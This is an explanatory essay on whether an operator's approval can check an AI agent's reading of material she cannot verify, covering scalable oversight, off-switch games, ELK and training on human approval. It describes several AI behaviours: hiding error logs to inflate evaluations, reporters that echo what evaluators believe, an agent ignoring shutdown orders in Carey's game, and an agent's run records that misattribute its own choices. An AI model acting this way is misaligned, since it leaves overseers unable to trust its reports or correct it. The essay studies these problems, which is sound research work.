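# Can an operator's confirmation check an AI agent's reading of material the operator cannot verify?

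## What an operator confirms when an agent asks

AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading material, asking questions, and filing forms or changing code. The *operator* is the person who gives an agent its task and answers its questions. Before acting, an agent often asks what the operator wants, states how it understands the documents, data or code it has read, and waits for the operator to agree. This agreement, the operator's *confirmation*, serves to catch misunderstandings before they do damage. It is an open question whether confirmation can still do so when the agent understands the material far better than the operator does.

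In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small manufacturing firm gives an agent a 900-page regulation and asks what the firm must do before it sells a new solvent. The agent reads the whole text and replies, "You want the cheapest compliant route, and the exemption covers you. Shall I proceed?" The owner, who has read the press summary, types "yes".

The owner's yes covers two claims. The first is that she cares more about cost than about getting to market by spring, which may be true and which she can judge for herself. The second is that the regulation's exemption applies. Her agreement does not make that true, and an inspector who finds that the exemption does not apply will not take her confirmation into account.

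### Wishes and readings

The claim about cost concerns a *wish*, while the claim about the exemption is a *reading*, the agent's account of what the source material (here the regulation) says or implies. Researchers call an operator's unstated wish *implicit intent*, and drawing it out with questions, options or examples *elicitation*.

Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief has to match the world, whereas a desire or an intention sets a condition that the world has to match. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 198 papers on interactive AI systems. If the owner wants the cheap route and the firm is on the expensive one, her wish is not mistaken. If the agent believes that the exemption applies but the text excludes solvents, the belief is wrong, no matter who agreed to it.

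Ram and colleagues describe several mechanisms, including one they call "confirm or correct", in which the system proposes a guess at what the user already has in mind and treats a correction as a sign that the guess was bad. The system asks because it cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one until the user answers. The same is true when an agent interprets material, but asking does not solve the problem if the user does not know the answer either. The survey covers tools for writing, coding and design and excludes systems that only help people to understand or analyse something, so it supports confirmation as a check on what users want but gives no evidence either way about confirmation as a check on an agent's reading.

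The operator's authority has limits even over wishes. Ram and colleagues distinguish an answer the user has but has not expressed from one the user has not yet formed. The owner may never have weighed cost against speed, in which case the agent's question helps create the wish it was meant to discover. Wishes also depend on readings, so she may favour the cheap route only because she believes it is lawful, and she would lose that reason if the exemption did not apply.

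*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) turns the distinction into a routing rule. Its agent asks the user about doubts over the goal and sends doubts about facts, such as a policy rule or the result of a computation, to a separate verifier that can use tools. When the doubt is factual, the agent's instructions forbid it to ask the user. An agent built this way would have asked the owner about cost and sent its question about the exemption to the verifier. This is a sensible division of labour, but it passes the difficulty on to the verifier, which can retrieve the right clause and still misread it.

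### Why an operator may be unable to check a reading

Operators fail to check readings because they lack skill, access to the material, or time and attention. People often confuse these causes, which have different remedies.

The term *capability gap* refers to lack of skill, meaning how much better the agent is than the operator at understanding the source material. This gap is also the main concern of research on *scalable oversight*, the search for methods by which a weaker supervisor can judge or steer a more capable system. The definition of scalable oversight has shifted from addressing a shortage of human time to addressing a shortage of human skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets a 2016 definition, about making good use of limited human oversight, beside a later one from *Measuring Progress on Scalable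 Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

Bowman and colleagues also took up *sandwiching*, a test design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Irving and Askell had anticipated it in 2019. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than experts. Non-experts, who understand what the task is but lack some skill or knowledge it needs, try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Unlike the solvent maker, the researchers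 have someone who can say afterwards whether the yes was a mistake.

The two tasks that Bowman and colleagues chose happen to separate a lack of skill from a lack of time. One was a set of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other was a set of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. An educated reader of English could answer these after reading for 15 to 30 minutes, but the researchers allowed only five. An extra half-hour would give participants enough time for the stories but would help little with the exam questions.

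Access is a separate problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an operator needs to judge an action may not be in the action on the screen. The owner saw one sentence about an exemption, but the conditions for it were in the regulation. Showing her the clause would help, but she might still not understand it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) distinguishes opacity, where people cannot get at an agent's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they can get at all of it and still cannot follow it.

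An operator may lack the time or attention to check what an agent asks them to confirm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes oversight that breaks down with the human still in place, and cites reports of military officers who approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. It adds that reliance on AI may erode the expertise that oversight needs, so a busy operator could eventually lose the skill to check the output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts understanding and resources as separate parts of the capacity to oversee, and observes that a company may have both but choose not to use them, to save money.

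The owner of the solvent firm is short of all of these, and an agent that only asks "Shall I proceed?" supplies none of them. A lawyer would supply the skill, a quoted clause would give some of the access, and waiting until the evening would give the owner time.

### How much a yes is worth

The value of a confirmation can be put as a number. Let the *likelihood ratio of a yes* be how much more often an operator agrees when a reading is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

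odds that the reading is right, after a yes = odds before × (chance of a yes if right ÷ chance of a yes if wrong).

Suppose an agent's readings of this kind are right 90 per cent of the time (odds of 9 to 1). Two operators each confirm 95 per cent of the right readings, but one also confirms 30 per cent of the wrong ones and the other confirms 93 per cent. The table shows the results for each operator over 1,000 readings, of which 900 are right.

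| | Operator who discriminates | Operator who nearly always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 95 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.2 | 95 ÷ 93 ≈ 1.02 |
| Right readings approved | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong readings approved | 30 | 93 |
| Wrong readings stopped | 70 | 7 |
| Chance that an approved reading is right | about 97% | about 90% |

The two operators treat right readings the same way and differ only in how they treat the 100 wrong ones. A yes from the second operator barely changes the probability that a reading is right.

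An overall approval rate is not enough to determine the ratio. These operators approve 88.5 and 94.8 per cent of everything they see, and a perfect checker would approve 90, so a high approval rate may mean that the operator is careless or that the agent is good. One needs the rate at which operators approve wrong readings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes a test that would estimate this rate. Evaluators put harmless but materially incorrect proposals in front of reviewers, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

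The ratio depends on the operator and the kind of error. The owner would probably notice if the agent recorded 400 workers instead of 40, but probably not if it missed a cross-reference on page 612 that takes solvents out of the exemption. A persuasive explanation doesn't help by itself, because if the agent gives one for right and wrong readings alike, the owner will agree more often with both.

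The same owner is much better at checking the agent's guesses about what she wants. Suppose she agrees to 98 per cent of the right guesses and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The ratio is then close to 20, and her agreement raises the probability that a guess is right from 90 per cent to more than 99 per cent. When one question covers both the agent's reading and her wishes, the agent, or whoever reads the record later, may mistakenly apply that ratio to the reading too.

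### Acknowledgement and demonstration

Psychologists have long studied what a "yes" establishes. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use *grounding* for the work people do together to establish the belief that a listener has understood what a speaker meant well enough for their current purpose. A lack of objections is poor evidence of understanding, because a listener who has misunderstood without noticing has nothing to object to. Clark and Brennan argue that people who waited only for signs of trouble would accept a lot with little justification.

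So people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. The most obvious kind is an acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or "yeah". The listener passes up a chance to ask for a repair, which implies that she thinks she has followed. But an acknowledgement reflects her opinion of her own understanding, so a listener who is confidently mistaken will often say "yeah" too. A demonstration, such as a paraphrase, shows what she understood, and the speaker can compare it with what he meant. A listener who has misunderstood will seldom paraphrase accurately.

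Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, ranked five kinds of evidence of understanding roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, a relevant next turn, acknowledgement, demonstration, and verbatim repetition. They expected people to want stronger evidence when the content is more complicated or the purpose more demanding. This fits the calls they studied to British directory enquiries, in which customers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, finds little evidence for the exact order. He thinks a demonstration is usually stronger than a verbatim repetition, which may show only that the listener heard the words. That objection still leaves acknowledgement below demonstration. Traum also mentions the computer user who has to click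 "okay" on an incomprehensible message before the machine will continue, a position close to the owner's.

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to AI agents and argue that the parties must verify that they understand each other, not just convey information. In the solvent case, when the agent restates the owner's wish, it demonstrates its understanding to the person who knows what she meant, and she judges it. When the agent states its reading, however, the owner is the listener and only acknowledges what it said.

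A demonstration from her would be better. If she explained in her own words which exemption applies and why her firm qualifies, she would show that she had understood the agent, but not that the agent had understood the regulation, because grounding concerns what a speaker meant and not whether it is true. The exercise might still help in practice, since an owner who has to spell out why her firm qualifies may notice a condition it does not meet.

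### ASPIRE's task interview

A working system shows how the routine looks when its designers have thought about who knows what. ASPIRE, which Derner, Kubalík and Babuška (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe, is an agent for system identification, the craft of finding equations for how a machine or process behaves from measurements of it. A session can begin from data files alone, with a "task interview". The agent examines the files and proposes what they show: the role of each column, the interval between samples, the range of the values. It then asks for what the data do not determine, such as what the system is, what the model is for, the units and any physical requirements. From the answers it writes a task brief, and the user confirms or edits this before the modelling starts. (Salesforce's *SFR-VibeTrain* follows a looser version, in which an agent infers the task from a dataset and the user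 approves a training plan.)

The agent asks about facts as well as the user's wishes. These facts include the units and the identity of the machine, which the user knows more about than the files record. The user's approval of the brief also covers the column roles, which are the agent's readings.

In the session that Derner and colleagues report, the agent started from the measurements of a small wheeled robot. It asked six questions over 15 turns, at a cost of $0.46, and produced a specification that matched a handwritten one on the form of the model, the output to score and the evaluation method. But one of the researchers played the user, and that person knew the robot and could have spotted a wrong column at a glance. The session is therefore evidence that the interview runs, but not that it would protect someone who could not read the data. The researchers plan trials with outside users.

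Later in the same session, the user asked for the evidence behind doubtful terms in two of the agent's candidate models, which was more useful than agreeing. One term was a "dead zone" of commands to which the robot supposedly does not respond. The agent reported that 5 of the 450 training samples lay inside the dead zone, and withdrew both models.

The agent's accounts of its own work also needed checking. Derner and colleagues compared 30 written records, from separate runs without a user, with the logs of what the agent had done. Nine records each contained one wrong or overstated claim about where a model's structure came from. In some of these, the agent credited a choice to an analysis it had run only afterwards. A user who saw only the record would have had no reason to object.

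### Two opposed answers

On one view, asking remains worthwhile however capable the agent is. Microsoft's design guidance tells designers to offer the user a "Did you mean…?" question or a set of options, and Microsoft's *Pattern 10A* lists avoiding errors, by making intent explicit before the system acts, as one of the benefits. Bansal and colleagues expect dialogue to help users catch misconceptions before an agent does something irrevocable. More ambitiously, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) aims to bring users' supervision close to an expert's even when they can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably verify what they get. The solvent case also supports asking. Whether an exemption applies depends on the firm as well as the text, and the owner knows the firm, so a good question could bring out a fact that overturns the agent's reading.

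Bodkin and colleagues take the opposing view that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". They are writing about AI research staff, and they expect the volume of output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is too hard for experts. They propose that the responsible people explain their work to independent auditors, without help from an AI, instead of just acknowledging it, and that a failed audit pause the work. An empty approval can also do harm. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that if sign-off is a formality, the agent is operating with more autonomy than the policy states, and anyone who relies on the policy will be misled.

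People who favor asking the operator and people who oppose it contradict each other less often than they seem to, because much of the argument for asking is about what the operator wants, while much of the argument against it is about whether the agent has read the material correctly. They do disagree about whether better questions, explanations or opposing arguments can get a non-expert to reject wrong readings far more often than right ones.

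## Models of an assistant that consults a less informed person

An agent that consults its operator may have different goals from hers, or she may know too little for her answer to help. Mathematical models can separate these two problems. Most give the agent exactly the operator's goals, so they show how much her answer helps when the only difficulty is what the agent and operator each know.

### Assistance games

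In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors. The 2016 game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how actions change the state. The shared reward depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents the person's preferences. The person observes θ, while the agent starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it based on what the person does.

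For the owner of the solvent firm, θ would record how much she cares about cost and about reaching the market by spring. The agent has a reason to ask her, because its payoff depends on θ and her answer is evidence about θ. Early studies used about ten possible values of θ or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* works with about 10^400. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for a class of games in which the agent can resolve its doubt in a single step, as it might by asking one good question about what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that over many rounds the person and the agent can learn faster if they first agree on what the person's actions will mean.

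Early analyses assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. The agent is unsure only about what the person wants, and it knows nothing about the world that she doesn't. This kind of game can represent the question about cost, but not the agent's reading of the exemption.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person. It does not know U but has a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

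A rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as much as U and at least as much as 0, so the same holds on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the better choice without asking. Asking is strictly better whenever the agent assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

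Suppose the solvent maker's agent is deciding whether to file under the exemption. Filing is worth +10 if the exemption applies, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 if it does not. Filing without asking therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a perfect checker, who would allow every good filing and stop every bad one, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

This is the formal argument for an agent to ask the person, however capable the agent is. It assumes that the agent wants whatever is best for the person and that the person knows whether U is positive. The owner knows her own wishes, but here U also depends on what the regulation says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in passing that the two players may know different things about the world, but in their example the agent lacks a fact that the human has.

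They also show that waiting has no advantage if the person's answer is unrelated to U. If she allows actions with a fixed probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting (E[U]) and switching off (0).

### An operator who makes mistakes

Most operators fall between a perfect checker and a random one. The table gives the value of asking three kinds of operator about the same filing, compared with a value of 4 for acting without asking.

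| Operator | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Rarely objects | 15% | 3% | 4.36 |
| Often objects | 73% | 38% | about 3.9 |

The operator who rarely objects saves 0.2 × 0.15 × 20 = 0.60 by stopping bad filings and loses 0.8 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.24 by stopping good ones. The net gain is 0.36, so the agent should not ask if taking her time and delaying the filing would lose more than that. Her yes raises the probability that the filing is good only from 80 to 82 per cent. Since the agent would have filed anyway, all the gain comes from her objections.

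The operator who often objects catches far more bad filings, but the agent would still do better not to consult her. With these payoffs, asking is worthwhile only if the operator stops bad actions more than twice as often as good ones, and she stops them just under twice as often. The percentages are illustrative, and actual ones can be measured from the logs of deployed systems.

Her figures come from the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for human error. The chance that the person allows an action is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes, and the table uses β = 20. Under this formula, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and even the worst judge does no worse than chance, so no value of β produces an operator who approves 85 per cent of harmful actions. The model therefore does not cover an operator who agrees by default with an agent she cannot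 check, and higher stakes will not by themselves help her understand the regulation.

The same paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the right action is fairly clear and the child's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five statistics.

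A designer could make an agent ask more often by making it less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, though, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point gave it more reason to wait but lowered the value it produced.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives a series of orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. The agent infers her preferences from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. They prove that the best possible agent obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run this advantage is larger when the person is more error-prone.

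This advantage depends on an accurate model of her preferences. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. When the agent's model left out some of the features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than an agent that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm and made the agent more obedient. If the solvent maker cares about her standing with the firm's neighbours and the agent's model omits this, the agent may treat a sensible refusal as a mistake. Milli and colleagues tested a safeguard in which the agent obeys the first ten orders, checks whether its model can account for them, and keeps obeying if the model cannot.

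### A wrong model of what the operator values

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the agent may have the wrong formula for the person's rewards. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

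The faulty agent prefers the risky option whatever θ is. An order to shut down may inform it about θ, but neither value gives it a reason to stop, so it ignores the order. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose by using the agent, whatever orders she gives.

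The agent in this game maximises what it believes is the person's reward, and it never considers that its formula might be wrong. Carey compares it with an agent that has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. With that rule, the person can order the safe option and shut down any agent that takes the risky path, which gives an expected value of 0.9. The protection fails again if the agent can avoid situations where the rule applies.

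Carey's result favours making "do not proceed without a yes" a fixed rule that the agent cannot set aside based on its own estimates. If the agent can't get around the rule, the owner's refusal takes effect, but she still has to know when to refuse.

### An operator who sees less than the agent

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the two players different information. In their main example, an agent has some code that would delete files the operator no longer wants. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code suits the older or the newer version. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

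| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks for permission but cannot tell the operator which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, although it then sometimes causes a loss of 1 that the operator could have prevented. Even though the operator is perfectly rational and the agent has exactly the same goals, her permission is worth less because she does not know which code she is approving.

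If either player could tell the other what they know, they would run the code only when it was compatible with the computer and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make every decision alone without loss. A player can put the other in this position by passing on everything it has observed.

In the solvent case, the owner can tell the agent in a few minutes what she wants, how many people she employs and what goes into the solvent, but the agent cannot get her to understand 900 pages in that time. If the agent shares her goals, then by the theorem it is better to ask her for facts and wishes than to ask her to approve a conclusion.

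How often an agent asks the operator is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks if the operator sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the agent asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Letting the agent send more messages can also make it ask less often.

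When the agent and the operator both play as well as possible, more information or communication never lowers their payoff. Garber and colleagues show that if the operator infers nothing from the fact that the agent has asked, giving the operator more information can leave both worse off.

The model assumes a single round, a rational operator and feedback that takes no time or effort. It also assumes that both players receive the same payoff, which Garber and colleagues acknowledge may leave out things the operator cares about. If so, an agent that maximises this payoff by skipping her approval could act against her wishes.

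### Why a well-meaning agent might hide information

Even an agent that shares the operator's goals may have reason to withhold information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the agent can see which versions will work with her other software. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove items from the list, and its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. If she knows the agent does this, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one.

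An agent that can tell the person which versions work has no need to hide the others. Emmons and colleagues prove this for a channel that the agent can use without penalty and that can carry everything it knows. They caution that real communication takes time and that people and AI systems will sometimes misunderstand each other.

An assistant can also have a reason to hide information from a person who makes mistakes. In one example, an operator has to choose between two settings of a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so with the summary she compares an average of 4 with 0. Under the error formula with β = 1, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when the manual shows that the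 better setting is worth only 1.

A third reason an agent might disguise the options is to make the person's choice reveal a preference that the agent will need to know later. Emmons and colleagues show that this reason disappears if she can state her preferences directly.

An agent that gives the owner one sentence about the exemption may therefore help her decide well. But the sentence also makes her less able to notice that the agent has misread the clause, and an agent with different goals could write the same sentence.

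### What training on approval rewards

It is harder to assume that an agent shares its operator's goals if its developers trained it on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the agent for outputs that the model predicts they would prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what the agent learns when these evaluators see only part of what it did. In the paper's model, training selects the behaviour that the evaluator believes is most valuable, which may not be the behaviour that actually is.

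In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. Training will favour hiding errors if the evaluator thinks a log without error messages is unlikely to conceal a failure, but not if she is suspicious enough.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better to the evaluator by making her overestimate its work more than she otherwise would. They also define *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop her underestimating its work, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Their theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. If training then settles on behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour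 must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best behaviour that training would not have chosen.

The theorem holds even if the agent does not intend to deceive. The training objective is the evaluator's estimate, so an agent that optimises it will exploit gaps in what she can see. If a developer trained an agent on the answers of operators like the solvent maker, a plausible misreading of the exemption would earn the same reward as a correct reading.

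### When modelling the evaluator's beliefs helps

A developer who knows what evaluators fail to see could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed to find the best behaviour. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback fit more than one account of what the evaluator wanted.

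Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this ambiguity disappears. They describe each output by the strength of certain features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. The evaluator likes or dislikes each feature by a fixed amount, which the learner does not know. The true worth of an output is

sum over features of (true strength × how much she likes the feature),

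and her rating is

sum over features of (strength she believes × how much she likes the feature).

The learner knows the true strength of each feature in the outputs, the strength the person believes it has, and her ratings. It can recover the true worth of every output unless a change in her preferences could alter the true worth of an output without changing any of her ratings. It can always do this if the true feature strengths of every output are a weighted sum of the strengths she believes the features have in the outputs she rated.

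Suppose the evaluator values valid code at +1 and a security flaw at −10. She gives +1 to a valid program because she misses its flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her ratings contain no information about how she values flaws, and a learner could even conclude that she likes them. But if she notices the flaw in another valid program, she rates it −9, and the learner can work out that she values a flaw at −10. It can then correct the first program's value to −9, even though she still thinks that program is fine.

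The learner can make this correction only because it already has the information that the first program is flawed. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs recovers her values but takes the facts about each output as given. In the solvent maker's case, this method could show how much she would mind filing unlawfully, but determining whether the filing is unlawful requires a correct reading of the regulation.

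Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, and describe making it reproduce the evaluator's mistakes as the most speculative part of the plan. Training an agent to report honestly what it knows would be another way to address the knowledge gap.

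### Cheap talk between parties with different goals

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender and a receiver with different goals. The sender knows a fact and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action. Economists call this *cheap talk* because sending a message does not itself affect either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot verify the message. Here the agent is the sender and the operator is the receiver.

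In the standard example, the fact x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For the solvent firm, x could be the share of her budget that the regulation requires the owner to spend on compliance. She chooses a share y and wants it to equal x, so her loss is (y − x)². The agent wants her to spend a little more, so its loss is (y − x − b)², where b is the agent's *bias*. Both parties know b.

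If the owner took every report at face value, the agent would report x + b. She would expect this and subtract b, and the agent would then gain by exaggerating further. Exact reports therefore cannot be sustained in equilibrium, but a set of vague messages can. Each message places x only within a certain interval, and the owner responds by choosing the midpoint.

For the agent to report the interval truthfully, it must be indifferent between two neighbouring messages when x is exactly on the boundary between them. Its preferred amount, x + b, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints, which happens only if each interval is wider than the one before it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has width w, their widths add up to

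Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Because w must be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, the agent can use at most three messages, which report that x is between 0 and 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or between 0.47 and 1. With a bias of 1/4 or more, only one message is possible, and the owner learns nothing from it. These are upper limits, since there is always an outcome in which she ignores the agent's messages.

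The owner in this model has no information of her own about x, so her response depends only on the agent's message. For any reading the agent states, she is equally likely to agree whether it is right or wrong, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence that the reading is right. If the agent has no bias, it can report x precisely and she can safely rely on the report, but her agreement still adds no further evidence.

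## Whether an agent can be trained to report its reading honestly

An operator who cannot check an agent's reading has to rely on the agent to report it honestly. Training on people's approval does not ensure honest reports, so researchers have looked for methods that would.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

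A series of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could not forecast such a video accurately unless its calculations somehow represented the tampering. They call this information *latent knowledge*. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is how to train the system to report it when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

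The owner's press summary is like the camera. Nothing in it suggests that the exemption might not apply, but an agent that has read page 612 may have information showing that it doesn't.

### Two reporters with the same training score

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

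Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's account of the world into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond there?"

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person watching |
|---|---|---|---|
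| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by tampering | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only safe diamonds and obvious thefts, the direct translator and the human simulator both get full marks. Adding hidden thefts would penalize the direct translator, because the person would mark its correct answers as wrong. If people mark 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 20, the human simulator copies their mistakes and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 980.

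An agent trained on operators' confirmations has the same incentive. If the solvent maker's agent became a perfect human simulator, it would state only readings that she would accept, and her confirmation would not be evidence that they were right. Asking the agent whether it was sure would not help either, because it would give the answer she expected.

### Better-informed evaluators and simpler reporters

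Christiano and colleagues examine possible solutions through a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for any conceivable case where it would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible case is enough to reject the method, so their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would usually fail.

One proposal is to have AI assistants teach the evaluators more about the world. The evaluators could then label cases that would have fooled them before, and a reporter that simulated an uninformed person would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate the better-informed evaluators instead, and the predictor may have learned things that nobody could explain to them with a similar amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that corrupts the vault's memory through a transistor effect based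 on physics that people do not understand. The new reporter would score perfectly in training but miss that attack.

Teaching the solvent maker about the regulation would have a similar effect. She would catch more misreadings, and an agent trained on her answers would have to be right more often. But on points she still didn't understand, training would again give the agent no incentive to report the truth rather than what she believes.

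Another proposal is to penalise complexity in the reporter, which might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones.

In the counterexample, the human model's size stays fixed as the predictor grows, but the dictionary may keep growing. For instance, if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even a question about how many people are in a room could need a long translation. If the dictionary grows enough, the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and the penalty selects it. This is most likely to happen when the capability gap is wide, which is also when the operator most needs an honest answer.

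The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals. About 90 per cent of them fell into a few main families, and the center had a counterexample to each family. One family rewarded reporters whose answers differ between a safe diamond and a hidden theft that look identical on camera. A human simulator would normally give the same answer to both, but it could earn the reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video. Before the contest, Christiano had put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

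### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem exactly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A variable is *observable* to someone who can see its value directly when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise. In ELK, the variable is latent to the people asking about it, whether or not the agent can see it.

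An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if, for every other possible value z,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = z | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own.

An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, and so repeats one of their rare mistakes. Similarly, an agent that misread the exemption and reported what it believed would be honest, but the solvent maker would still break the law. The definition also requires only a best guess, so an agent could honestly tell her "The exemption covers you" if it thought the exemption had a 51 per cent chance of applying.

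Their results concern *robustly capable* agents, which choose the best policy for their goal however circumstances change. If the agent's observations settle the question, then under some technical conditions a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would therefore reward honesty, provided the evaluator knew which answers were true.

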